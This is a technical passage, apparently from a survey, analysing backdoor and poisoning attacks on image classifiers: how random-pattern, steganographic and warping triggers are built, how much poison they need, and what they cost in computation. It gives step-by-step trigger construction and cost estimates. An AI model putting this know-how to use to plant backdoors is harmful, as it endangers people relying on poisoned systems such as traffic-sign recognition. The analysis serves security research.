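At 4 levels and above, poisoning adds essentially nothing to the success rate, because the triggers are adversarial perturbations that already fool a clean model. The 100% success rate is therefore very little evidence of a backdoor. Narisada and colleagues recognise the overlap and present their attack as a generalisation of adversarial perturbations that also works without poisoning. Their comparison with the patch attack is uneven because a patch has almost no effect on a clean model.

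There is evidence of a real backdoor effect at a perturbation budget of 2 levels, where 100 poisoned images raised the attack's success rate by 15.6 percentage points and 400 raised it to 90.2%. Poisoning also helped the attack on a 20-class model at a budget of 4 levels, where accuracy on triggered images fell from 13.0% to 1.6%. For one pair of classes, unicycle and plunger, success rose from 62% to 100%. Poisoning can therefore strengthen a weakness the model already has, much as it does with universal perturbations, but only when the perturbation alone leaves room for improvement.

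Narisada and colleagues also measured visibility with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Lower scores mean more similar images. The patch scored 0.083, while their triggers scored 0.043 at 1 level, 0.112 at 2 levels and 0.560 at 16. By this measure, the new trigger is less visible than the patch only at 1 level, where the attack almost always fails. But LPIPS is a poor guide to this comparison, because a person would notice the patch at once. The researchers suggest that the patch scores well because it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, whereas their perturbation covers the whole image.

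Hiding the trigger this way requires gradient computation for the images used in the attack, whereas pasting a patch requires no passes through a network. The attacker optimises each triggered source image for up to 5,000 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass, and then uses as much computation again for each poisoned image. The attacker also needs gradients from the victim model, or from a good surrogate, to make each new triggered image.

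Narisada and colleagues reply that the attacker can make the triggered images together with the poison and store them until they are needed. That would work for an attacker who uploads pictures to an online service, but not for one who puts a sticker on a road sign and waits for a car's camera to photograph it.

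## A random pixel pattern made without gradients

Universal perturbations and hidden-trigger attacks both require gradients from a model before the attacker can produce any poisoned images. BadNets required no gradients because its trigger was an arbitrary patch, but the patch was easy to see. Wang and colleagues designed a trigger that is as simple to make as a BadNets patch but much fainter. It is a pattern trigger, meaning the attacker fixes it by a rule or at random without using a model. It randomly raises or lowers nearly every pixel by the same small amount.

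### Building the pattern

The attacker chooses a magnitude m, such as 4 brightness levels out of 255, and then does the following:

1. Draw a small grid of random signs for each colour channel, and turn each plus into +m and each minus into −m.
2. Enlarge the grid by repeating each value over a block of pixels.
3. Mirror the result, so that the right half reflects the left half.
4. Add the pattern to the image, and cut any value below 0 or above 255 back to that limit.

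On MNIST, the pattern covers 24 by 24 of the 28 by 28 pixels, in blocks of 4 by 4. The left half is three blocks wide and six blocks high, and its 18 random signs determine the whole trigger. Suppose one block has a minus sign and m is 10. A grey pixel with a value of 120 in that block drops to 110, but a black pixel stays at 0, the minimum. Only the blocks with a plus sign therefore change a digit's black background.

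The same stored pattern works for every image, so the trigger is input-agnostic. Making the pattern and adding it to an image take a few simple operations per pixel value. Adding it takes 3,072 additions for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Gradient methods take far more work per pixel than adding the pattern does. Wang and colleagues contrast the two approaches' growth rates, but the work in a convolutional network also grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. Adding the pattern takes one addition per pixel value, while one forward pass of ResNet-18 on a 224-by-224 image takes about 1.8 billion multiply-and-add steps, or about 12,000 per pixel value. Gradient methods need many such passes.

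The attacker trains the whole model, as the contractor does in the BadNets scenario. Wang and colleagues consider a cloud service that trains networks for its customers, where a rogue employee or an intruder plants the backdoor. Guo and colleagues call this level of access "full control".

The experiments used only part of that control. Wang and colleagues added the trigger to 5% of the training images, gave those images the target label and trained the model for 100 epochs. An outsider who could slip wrongly labelled images into someone else's training set might achieve something similar, but they did not study that scenario. Because the labels are wrong, this is not a clean-label attack.

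LIRA trains the trigger and the classifier together. Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker can instead choose the trigger before training the classifier, because the universial approximation theorem shows that a neural network can approximate any continuous function. But the theorem guarantees only that a large enough network exists. It does not guarantee that training will find the right weights in a ResNet-18, or that a network trained on a few thousand triggered images will recognise the trigger in new ones. The case for a random trigger therefore depends on experiments and on an argument about how small changes add up.

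### How small changes add up

A detector could multiply each pixel value by the pattern's sign at that pixel, +1 or −1, and add up the products. We assume for now that every pixel has its own random sign. The trigger raises the pixels with a plus sign by m and lowers those with a minus sign by m, so it adds m to every product and mM to the total over M pixel values.

The image also contributes to the total, but about half of its products are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel. The remainder is typically about √(MC), where C is the average of the squared pixel values. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, C is 127.5² + 255²/12, or 21,675.

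The trigger's contribution grows in proportion to M, while the image's grows only with the square root of M. With m = 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, the trigger adds 12,288 to the total, and the image typically contributes about 8,160 in either direction. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the trigger adds 602,112 and the image about 57,120. With the same change to each pixel, the trigger's contribution rises from 1.5 times the image's to more than 10 times.

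Wang and colleagues put this argument in terms of a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant called the bias, and signals a trigger if the result is positive. They use the trigger itself as the weights, and choose the bias so that the threshold is halfway between the average sum without the trigger and the average sum with it. This gives

success = 1 − Q( (m/2) · √(M/C) )

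Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. Because the threshold is halfway, the formula also gives the share of clean images that the perceptron correctly ignores. With m = 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, the expression in brackets is 0.75 and the success rate is 77%. A success rate of 99.9% requires a value of 3.09, so

m = 2 × 3.09 × √(21,675 / M)

This gives 16.4 levels for a CIFAR-10 image, where M is 3,072, and 2.3 levels for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Larger images should therefore be able to carry fainter triggers.

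### Enough for one detector

Wang and colleagues call this value of m a lower bound. They reason that the perceptron only detects the trigger, whereas a real classifier also has to recognise what is in the picture. However, the calculation covers only one detector with fixed weights. Under the stated assumptions, 16.4 levels are enough for that detector, but a better one might need fewer.

Subtracting the mean pixel value improves the detector. C includes the average brightness of the pixels as noise, although anyone can calculate that average in advance. Subtracting 127.5 from every value leaves only the variance, 255²/12 or about 5,419, which is a quarter of C. This halves the required m, to 8.2 levels for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 for the larger one. The attacker knows the pattern, so they can make this correction by adjusting the perceptron's bias, without new weights. Wang and colleagues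 note that developers often normalise images before training, which includes subtracting the mean.

The trigger is even easier to detect in real photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose a detector divides a CIFAR-10 image into 1,536 pairs of neighbours and uses only the roughly 768 pairs in which the pattern has opposite signs. The trigger changes the difference within each of these pairs by 2m. If the pixels were independent, these differences would have a standard deviation of about 104 levels, and the detector would need an m of 11.6 levels for 99.9% success. If the standard deviation is only 20 levels and the pairs vary independently of one another, an m of 2.2 levels is enough.

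### The claimed gain from repetition

Wang and colleagues also claim that enlarging and mirroring the pattern lowers the required m. If a block is R_H pixels wide and R_V pixels high, 2·R_H·R_V pixels share each random sign, because mirroring doubles the count. According to their formula, this divides the required m by the square root of that number. With 4-by-4 blocks, 32 pixels share a sign, so the required m would fall by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

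This gain does not follow if the pixels are independent, which the derivation assumes. Wang and colleagues treat the 32 pixels as one large pixel and spread the required change evenly over them. The trigger changes the sum of the 32 pixels by 32m, but the derivation gives that sum the standard deviation of a single pixel, about 74 levels after subtracting the mean. The sum of 32 independent pixels has a standard deviation √32 times as large, about 416, which exactly cancels the claimed gain.

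A direct calculation for the whole image gives the same answer. With the mean subtracted, the trigger still adds mM to the detector's total and the image contributes about 74·√M, regardless of which pixels share a sign. If the detector does not subtract the mean, it performs worse with repetition, because the average brightness of the pixels in each group also adds up. In real photographs, repetition also prevents the detector from using differences within a block, because the trigger changes all of the block's pixels by the same amount.

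The table compares the published bounds for 99.9% success with the values that the formula gives without the repetition gain.

| Dataset | Pixel values covered (M) | Published bound on m | Without the repetition gain | Also subtracting the mean | m used by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 576 | 5.94 | 37.9 | 19.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,352 | 2.94 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 4 |
| BTSR | 124,848 | 0.12 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3 |

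(For CIFAR-10, the paper gives M as 2,325, apparently a misprint for 28 × 28 × 3. The published bounds are also about a tenth lower than the paper's own formula gives with C = 21,675.)

The bound for BTSR has no practical meaning, because saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away a change of 0.12.

### What trained networks do

The experiments confirm that the formula is not a lower bound for trained networks. At m = 1 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 assigned the target label to 92.5% of triggered images, while the formula predicts about 57% without the repetition gain and 82% with it. The network was also less sensitive to the magnitude than the formula suggests, since raising m to 6 increased the success rate only to 96.5%.

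The particular random pattern seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with five patterns on each dataset, and success rates on the same dataset differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. This suggests that a network can learn almost any pattern of this kind, at least when the attacker controls training and can change labels.

The trigger also probably doesn't depend much on a weakness in clean models. At m = 3, the BTSR pattern has a norm of about 1,060, roughly half that of the random perturbations that rarely fooled CaffeNet in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests. The networks and images differ, and a pattern made of blocks may not act like ordinary noise, but such a pattern is unlikely to often lead a clean network to one chosen class. The backdoor training therefore probably accounts for most of the success, as with the patch of Saha and colleagues.

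A real bound has to account for what a model learns from the poisoned data. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) derive upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's performance on clean and triggered data. They use these results, which apply to any constant trigger, to study which direction of change is most effective and when an imperceptible trigger succeeds.

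*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least (the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue). This result is for linear classifiers trained on simulated data in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so this direction is likely to be a fine pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, as in the example of paired pixels. A random pattern contains some of this alternation, but enlarging the pattern into blocks removes much of it.

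The same analysis also contradicts the perceptron formula, in which success always rises with m. In a trained classifier, success peaks at some trigger strength and then falls, because very strong triggers push the training loss into its tail, where it is nearly flat. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same general behaviour. Wang and colleagues' results for 1 to 6 levels can't confirm or rule out a peak, because the differences between levels are not much larger than those between random patterns.

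### Other triggers made without gradients

An even simpler pattern is a fixed grid of brightened pixels, which Liao and colleagues compared with their trigger based on a universal perturbation. To make this "static mask", the attacker divides the image into small squares, picks one position within the square at random and brightens the pixel at that position in every square by the same amount. Only the position is random, so squares of 2 by 2 pixels allow only four masks for a given brightness.

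Wang and colleagues object that an outsider could work out the static mask by trying every square size and brightness. They draw their own signs from a cryptographically secure random number generator so that nobody can predict them. But their MNIST pattern has only 18 signs, so someone who knew the layout and the magnitude could try all 262,144 possible patterns.

On German traffic signs, the static mask worked much better when the attacker had the victim's training images. With 10,000 poisoned images and a change of 10 levels, its success rate was 88.2% when the attacker made the poison from those images and 50.9% when the attacker had only separate ones. Using separate images lowered the success rate of the trigger based on a universal perturbation by only 6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues suggest that a network must be trained on an arbitrary pattern in many different pictures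 to learn the pattern instead of memorising the pictures. A universal perturbation already affects the network, so it needs less variety.

The static mask did much better on MNIST. Ten poisoned images with a change of a single level were enough to make the network read a 0 as a 2 nearly 100% of the time. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the digits' simple features and clean backgrounds. The theory for linear classifiers is consistent with this explanation, because black background pixels hardly vary from one digit to the next and even a tiny change there stands out.

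Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, instead used steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside another file, to hide text in the image. A computer stores each pixel value as eight binary digits, or bits, and changing the last bit changes the value by only one level. The attacker converts the text to bits and writes them over the last bits of the pixel values, one after another. A value of 138, or 10001010 in binary, becomes 139 if the next bit of the text is 1 and stays at 138 if it is 0.

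Li and colleagues usually embedded the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which takes 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the last bit of each holds one bit of the text. The remaining 928 bits go into the second-to-last bit of the first 928 values, so those values can change by up to 3 levels and the others by at most 1. The attack had a success rate of 96.6% on CIFAR-10 when 4% of the source class, rather than 4% of the whole training set, was poisoned.

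Unlike adding a pattern, overwriting changes a value only if its old last bit differs from the new one. If the old last bits are 0 and 1 equally often, a 1 bit in the text raises a value by half a level on average, and a 0 bit lowers it by the same amount. On average, the trigger therefore resembles a random pattern with m = 0.5.

This helps explain why retraining converged faster with longer text. With 200 characters, which cover about half of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, it took 300 epochs. With 600 characters, it took 11. The longer text fills the last bit of every value and more than half of the second-to-last bits, where overwriting shifts a value by a full level on average. Both triggers take almost no computation to make, but the fainter one required about 27 times as many epochs of training.

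*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. The attacker draws a 4-by-4 grid of random arrows, scales them to a chosen strength, and interpolates between them to get a smooth field that covers the image. Each pixel of the altered image takes its value from a slightly shifted position in the original. The attacker uses the same warp for every image. Two numbers describe each arrow, so 32 random numbers determine the trigger.

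The perceptron argument does not apply to a warp. A warp leaves areas of even colour unchanged and alters pixels mainly near edges, brightening or darkening them depending on the picture. Over many images, these changes largely cancel, so a fixed weighted sum of the pixels would reveal little about whether an image was warped. The network has to learn something about shapes or the traces that interpolation leaves.

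Nguyen and Tran's attacker also trains the model. About 10% of the training images carry the warp and the target label. Another 20% carry the warp with random disturbances added but keep their correct labels, which teaches the network to respond only to the chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the target label to 99.6% of images with the chosen warp and correctly classified 93.6% of images with a disturbed warp. The random draw made little difference, as with Wang and colleagues' patterns, and eight different warps all had success rates close to 99.4%.

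Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The backdoor still worked on 96% of the photos of warped images, and the network correctly classified 98% of the photos of clean ones.

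## The computation compared

The random pattern takes almost no computation to generate, which Wang and colleagues present as one of its main advantages over AdvGAN, universal perturbations and hidden triggers. How much computation an attacker saves depends on whether one counts the work done once, the work repeated for every image, or both.

| Method | Networks the attacker runs | What the gradients change | Work done once | Work for each triggered image |
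|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Generator, discriminator, and victim model or surrogate | Weights of the generator and discriminator | Training the generator | One forward pass through the generator |
| LIRA | Generator and classifier | Weights of both | Training both | One forward pass through the generator |
| Universal perturbation | Victim model or surrogate | The shared perturbation | Optimising it over many images | One addition per pixel value |
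| Hidden trigger with a patch | A trained feature extractor | Pixels of the poisoned images | Making the poisoned images | Pasting the patch |
| Random pattern | None | Nothing | Drawing the random signs | One addition per pixel value |

Only LIRA's row includes training the backdoor. The other methods still require training a model on the poisoned images to create one.

### What O(CWH) means

Wang and colleagues report that making their pattern and adding it to an image takes O(CWH) steps, where C is the number of colour channels, W the width and H the height. This means the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of pixel values, so doubling an image's width and height would quadruple the work.

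The computation for gradient methods grows in much the same way, but with a much larger multiplier. BTSR has 4,570 training images, so optimising a universal perturbation over them for ten epochs takes 45,700 pairs of forward and backward passes. With ResNet-18, this requires about 1.6 billion multiply-and-add steps per pixel value, compared with a few for the pattern.

*Checkerboard* gives the same kind of estimate for its formula-based trigger. For images with d pixel values, making the trigger takes O(d) steps and adding it to m training images takes O(md).

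### Times on one server

A GPU does many of those 1.6 billion steps at once, so the measured gap is much smaller. Wang and colleagues timed their pattern and six other methods on a server with an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and BTSR. They trained AdvGAN for 60 epochs, which gave the highest success in their tests, and optimised the universal perturbation for 10, following Shafahi and colleagues.

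Two of the timed methods, Trojaned NN and RobNet, use gradients to make a patch. The Trojaned NN attacker starts from a trained model, picks well-connected neurons in its second-to-last layer, and looks for a patch that activates them as strongly as possible. The attacker then trains the model further on images with the patch. RobNet extends this to several patches or positions. Both attacks install a backdoor, so they are more comparable to the random pattern than AdvGAN is.

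The table gives the trigger-generation time in seconds. The ranges cover different versions of the same attack.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | BTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| Universal perturbation | 47 | 147 | 30 |
| AdvGAN | 264 | 512 | 486 |
| Trojaned NN | 4.0–10 | 295–367 | 1,056–1,372 |
| RobNet | 4.2–12 | 255–1,011 | 2,413–4,464 |

BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack have no entry because the attacker simply chooses a patch.

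On CIFAR-10, training AdvGAN's generator took about 31,000 times as long as making the pattern, and computing the universal perturbation took about 8,900 times as long. On BTSR the ratios were only about 490 and 30, although one might expect its much larger images to slow gradient methods more.

One reason is that BTSR has about an eleventh as many training images as CIFAR-10, so an epoch is much shorter. If BTSR had 50,000 images and AdvGAN's time grew in proportion, training the generator would take about 5,300 seconds, or 5,400 times as long as making the pattern.

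The rest of the difference comes from the pattern, which took 60 times as long to make for BTSR as for CIFAR-10. This roughly fits O(CWH), since the BTSR images have 49 times as many pixel values. But a second is a long time for drawing a few hundred random signs and copying them into blocks. That is about 8 microseconds for each value the pattern covers, which suggests that the program handles the values one at a time. *Checkerboard* took less than 0.1 seconds to make its pattern and add it to 520 photographs of the same size. With faster code, the BTSR ratios might therefore have been much higher.

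Trojaned NN and RobNet took longer on BTSR than on CIFAR-10, whereas AdvGAN and the universal perturbation took less time. This is probably because Trojaned NN and RobNet optimise a patch against a few neurons without running through the training set, so a small training set does not save them time. The slowest version of RobNet, with three patches, took 74 minutes.

### The time for each image

The next table gives the per-image time in milliseconds, from the same experiments.

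| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | BTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 0.086 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| AdvGAN | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| BadNets patch | 0.69 | 0.22 | 16 |
| Trojaned NN | 0.14–0.16 | 0.20–0.21 | 402–433 |
| RobNet | 0.13–0.18 | 0.20–0.25 | 85–113 |
| Hidden trigger | 773 | 162 | 8,170 |

The random pattern was the fastest on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the universal perturbation was slightly faster on BTSR. Both methods add a stored array to the image and clip the result to the permitted range, so the differences between them must come from the code or from chance variation between runs.

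The patch attacks show the same problem more clearly. A BadNets patch covers only part of the image, yet pasting it on a BTSR image took eight times as long as adding the pattern to every channel. Trojaned NN also uses a stored patch. Its time rose about 2,000-fold, from 0.2 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 to more than 400 on BTSR, which is more than pasting a patch requires, even on images with 49 times as many pixels.

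AdvGAN does more work for each image because it runs the generator. Its running time hardly changed between MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values. For such small images, starting each layer's computation on the GPU probably takes most of the two milliseconds. An attacker who alters many images together can spread this overhead across them.

Most of these times are short enough for live use. A camera recording 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and AdvGAN needed 3 milliseconds on BTSR. An attacker altering a video feed would therefore gain little from the pattern's speed, though they would have to keep AdvGAN's generator running.

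### Why the hidden trigger looks so slow

Optimising a poisoned training image for the hidden trigger took 162 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 seconds on BTSR, by far the longest times of the methods compared. This is one-off computation, because at test time the attacker only pastes a patch on the picture, as in BadNets, which took 0.22 milliseconds on CIFAR-10.

Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of each training set, the share that Wang and colleagues used for their pattern. That is 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 3,000 MNIST images or 228 BTSR images. At the measured speeds, making the hidden-trigger images would take about 7 minutes for CIFAR-10, 39 minutes for MNIST and 31 minutes for BTSR. Making the random pattern and adding it to the same number of images would take about 0.3 seconds for CIFAR-10 or MNIST and 1.4 seconds for BTSR.

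The pattern's advantage is therefore still very large. However, the hidden-trigger attacker may need fewer poisoned images and keeps their labels correct, which this comparison does not account for. Saha and colleagues used 100 poisoned images in their main experiment.

The hidden-trigger times are also hard to reconcile with the original method. MNIST images took almost five times as long as CIFAR-10 images, although they are smaller and the network was simpler. Saha and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations for CIFAR-10. At 162 milliseconds per image, each iteration would have to take about 0.016 milliseconds, including a forward and a backward pass. The CIFAR-10 run in the timing comparison probably used far fewer iterations.

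On ImageNet, Saha and colleagues took about five minutes to make each batch of 100 poisoned images on an NVIDIA Titan X, an older GPU, or about 3 seconds per image. They made 400 images in about 20 minutes but used only 100 of them, which works out to about 12 seconds per image used.

### Older timings of AdvGAN and universal perturbations

Xiao and colleagues reported that a trained AdvGAN generator altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds. In the same comparison, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. Per image, the generator was at least 200 times as fast as the 2 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues measured, most likely because it processed many images at once.

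Those figures leave out the time needed to train the generator, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose training takes 512 seconds, as it did for Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN saves at most 0.06 milliseconds per image compared with FGSM, so the attacker would have to alter at least 8.5 million images to make up the training time. Compared with the slow optimisation attack, which takes more than 10 seconds per image, about 50 images would be enough. Both numbers are rough because the hardware differed. AdvGAN is therefore a fast substitute for slow attacks, but its speed alone is a poor reason to choose it over FGSM.

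Universal perturbations have a longer record of timings. In the ImageNet comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, with ten passes through 5,000 images, the original algorithm took 2 hours 44 minutes on Inception-V1 and 1 hour 41 minutes on VGG-16. Their method took 8 minutes on Inception-V1 and 16 minutes on VGG-16.

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues timed several ways of finding a pattern that makes a clean ImageNet model give images of one class a chosen wrong label. They used 50 images and 1,000 epochs. If each epoch covers every image once, this is also 50,000 image passes, where an image pass is one image going forward and backward through the network. The table lists these results beside those of Wang and colleagues.

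| Universal perturbation | Image passes | Total time | Time per image pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, Inception-V1 | 50,000 | 482 s | 9.6 ms |
| Shafahi and colleagues, VGG-16 | 50,000 | 953 s | 19 ms |
| Tao and colleagues, ImageNet model | 50,000 | 21–23 min | 25–28 ms |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 on BTSR | 45,700 | 30 s | 0.65 ms |

The total time ranges from half a minute to more than 20 minutes, even though the number of passes is nearly the same. The A100 is faster than the GPUs available to Shafahi and colleagues in 2018, and ResNet-18 is a much lighter network than VGG-16. Code and batch size may account for much of the remaining difference. A reported time for computing a universal perturbation therefore applies only to the hardware, network and program used.

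Computing time also depends on the optimisation method. Tao and colleagues needed about 4 minutes with their own method and about 9 with Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs possible triggers. An adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's attack took between 14 and 18 hours because it repeatedly finds and removes the least important pixels, but it did not produce better triggers.

### Counting the whole attack

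The times for making a trigger don't include training, which is the largest part of the computation in most backdoor attacks. Wang and colleagues ran 100 epochs of backdoor training, which takes 5 million image passes on CIFAR-10, whereas making their trigger pattern requires no image passes.

If both used the full training set, AdvGAN's 60 epochs would take 3 million passes and the universal perturbation's 10 epochs would take 0.5 million. Attacking a clean model needs no further training, but using either method as a trigger also requires the 5 million passes of backdoor training.

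| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Making the trigger (million passes) | Training the backdoor (million passes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, clean model | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| AdvGAN, clean model | 3 | None | 3 |
| Random pattern | None | 5 | 5 |
| Universal perturbation as a trigger | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| AdvGAN's generator as a trigger | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Counted this way, the random pattern requires ten times as many passes as a universal perturbation used against a clean model, even though the pattern itself took a tiny fraction of the time to make. If the universal perturbation is also used as a trigger, the random pattern requires about 9% fewer passes in total. It requires about 38% fewer than AdvGAN's generator used as a trigger. These proportions are the same for MNIST and BTSR because the number of images cancels out.

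These totals count all passes equally, which understates AdvGAN's computation. Each AdvGAN training step runs the generator and the discriminator as well as the classifier, so 3 million AdvGAN passes take more computation than 3 million passes of ordinary training.

### Did each method use the full training set?

The measured times are some evidence that Wang and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to make their universal perturbation, rather than only 5,000 images, as Shafahi and colleagues did. With 5,000, the CIFAR-10 run would have used about as many images as the BTSR run and should have taken less time, because BTSR images are larger. The CIFAR-10 run actually took five times as long.

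AdvGAN's times are harder to explain. An AdvGAN epoch should take longer than a universal-perturbation epoch because it includes the same passes through the classifier plus the work on the other two networks. It did take longer on BTSR, at 8.1 seconds compared with 3.0, but on CIFAR-10 it took 8.5 seconds compared with 14.7. Either AdvGAN trained on fewer images or the two programs differed greatly in how efficiently they used the GPU. The figure of 3 million passes is therefore less certain than the figure of 0.5 million.

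Wang and colleagues don't report how long the poisoned training run took, but their other times allow a rough estimate. The universal perturbation took 147 seconds for 10 epochs with the same ResNet-18, so 100 epochs of training would take about 24 minutes at that speed, or about 14 minutes at AdvGAN's speed. By either estimate, training takes longer than making any of the CIFAR-10 triggers, except perhaps the slowest RobNet version, and at least about 50,000 times as long as making the pattern.

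*TooBad* (2026) measured about 5 minutes to optimise a faint trigger for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and about 2 hours for 50 epochs of backdoor training. Optimising the trigger was faster because the model stayed frozen and only a small number of trigger values changed. It also used small batches of random noise and no training data.

The optimised trigger may also have shortened training. The attack that used it came close to its best performance within 3 to 5 epochs, whereas the attacks used for comparison needed 30 to 50. At the reported speed, five epochs take about 12 minutes and 30 take 72, so 5 minutes spent on the trigger could save about an hour of training. A comparison of trigger-generation times alone would leave out this saving. However, the comparison involved whole attacks, so other differences between them may explain part of the saving.

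Training usually takes most of the computation, but in the original hidden-trigger attack, making the poison does. The victim trains only the last layer, on a small dataset. Because the other layers are frozen, the victim can compute each image's features once and reuse them. In the main ImageNet experiment, the attacker needed 2 million image passes to make 400 poisoned images, while the victim had 1,700 training images.

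### Who pays for the training

A contractor who trains a model for a customer has to run the 5 million passes with or without a backdoor, and replacing 5% of the images with poisoned ones adds no passes. The random pattern therefore adds only the fraction of a second it takes to make the poisoned images, plus any extra training runs if the first model is too inaccurate or the backdoor too weak. For this attacker, the ratio of 31,000 does compare the relevant amounts of computation, but the larger is less than 9 minutes of GPU time.

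When an attacker only supplies data, the victim runs the training. *Checkerboard* studies this case, in which the attacker slips correctly labelled images into a dataset that somebody else collects. An attacker who adds a backdoor to a public model and publishes the result, as in *TooBad*, has to run the training but may need only a few epochs of fine-tuning.

An attacker who uses AdvGAN or a universal perturbation on a finished model pays for no victim training at all.

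### The surrogate can cost more than the trigger

These savings shrink if the attacker cannot see inside the victim model and has to train a surrogate. Training a surrogate for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes 5 million passes, ten times as many as then computing the universal perturbation on it. The random pattern needs no surrogate, and avoiding that training may be more useful than saving the seconds or minutes it takes to make the trigger.

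Using a public network avoids most of this computation, as it did for Saha and colleagues. The computation is harder to reduce for AdvGAN's query-based attack, because dynamic distillation requires training the surrogate repeatedly and making new queries. The 0.01 seconds that Xiao and colleagues reported for 1,000 images does not include this training or querying.

Training the surrogate can take up most of the computation in a clean-label attack. Souri and colleagues' Sleeper Agent used about ten million image passes to train and retrain its CIFAR-10 surrogate. This would take about 49 minutes at the speed at which Wang and colleagues computed their universal perturbation. The ImageNet version used roughly 200 million passes, which would take about 36 hours at the speed measured on BTSR. Both speeds are for ResNet-18, the network Souri and colleagues attacked on ImageNet, but a different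 GPU or program could change the times several-fold.

Recent measurements in *Checkerboard* give similar figures for the time needed to prepare poisoned images on four datasets. Sleeper Agent, Narcissus and four other attacks that train surrogates or optimise images generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours). Three of them took 100,000 seconds or more on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The checkerboard pattern and an older attack that adds a fixed wave pattern each took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset.

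All these attacks keep the labels correct, so this comparison is fairer than Wang and colleagues' table of timings, which mixes clean-label attacks, attacks with changed labels and attacks without a backdoor. A formula could save a clean-label attacker more than a day, whereas the random pattern in Wang and colleagues' experiments saved at most 74 minutes compared with the slowest method.

### Does the cost deter anyone?

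The longest AdvGAN run that Wang and colleagues timed took eight and a half minutes on one GPU, which is unlikely to stop an attacker. Cloud companies rent GPUs like the A100 for a few dollars an hour, so the run would cost less than a dollar. Even 28 hours would probably cost at most about a hundred dollars. Getting into a position to train a customer's model or corrupt a company's dataset is much harder than paying for the computation.

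Attack researchers also treat such computing time as minor. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes an attack on the networks that find lane markings for driver-assistance systems. Making each poisoned image took 6 seconds, up from 1 second in earlier attacks. The researchers consider this generally acceptable because the attacker makes the images only once and can do so offline. Making 1,000 images would take 100 minutes instead of about 17.

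Computation time matters more when an attacker needs many triggers. AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each target class, so covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes would take about 85 minutes at the measured speed. Liao and colleagues' mask takes 147 seconds to compute and works for only one pair of classes, so masks for all 90 CIFAR-10 pairs would take almost four hours. Generating a random pattern for every pair would take less than two seconds, but the attacker would still have to train the model to respond to all 90.

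Defenders may have more to gain from fast trigger generation than attackers do. An attacker can choose one pair of classes, but a defender searching a model for triggers does not know which pair to look for. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs. Tao and colleagues called testing all of them infeasible and tested eight chosen at random. Their method takes a little over 4 minutes per pair, so testing every pair would take one GPU about eight years.

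## Success and visibility compared

Wang and colleagues report that the random pattern succeeds more often than AdvGAN and universal perturbations, and that it is less visible than several other triggers. They base the first claim on a comparison of a backdoored model with clean ones, and the second on two image-similarity scores, SSIM and LPIPS.

### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures in small overlapping windows, usually 7 to 11 pixels wide. The score for each window is a product of two fractions:

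SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁) × (2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the window's average brightness in each picture, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 255-level scale, prevent division by numbers near zero. The score is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and the minimum is −1.

Suppose a trigger raises a random half of a window's pixels by 5 levels and lowers the rest by 5. The average brightness stays the same, so only the right-hand fraction changes. The score falls to 0.73 in a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 2 levels, but only to 0.99 in gravel with a standard deviation of 40. People likewise notice noise more easily on a plain background.

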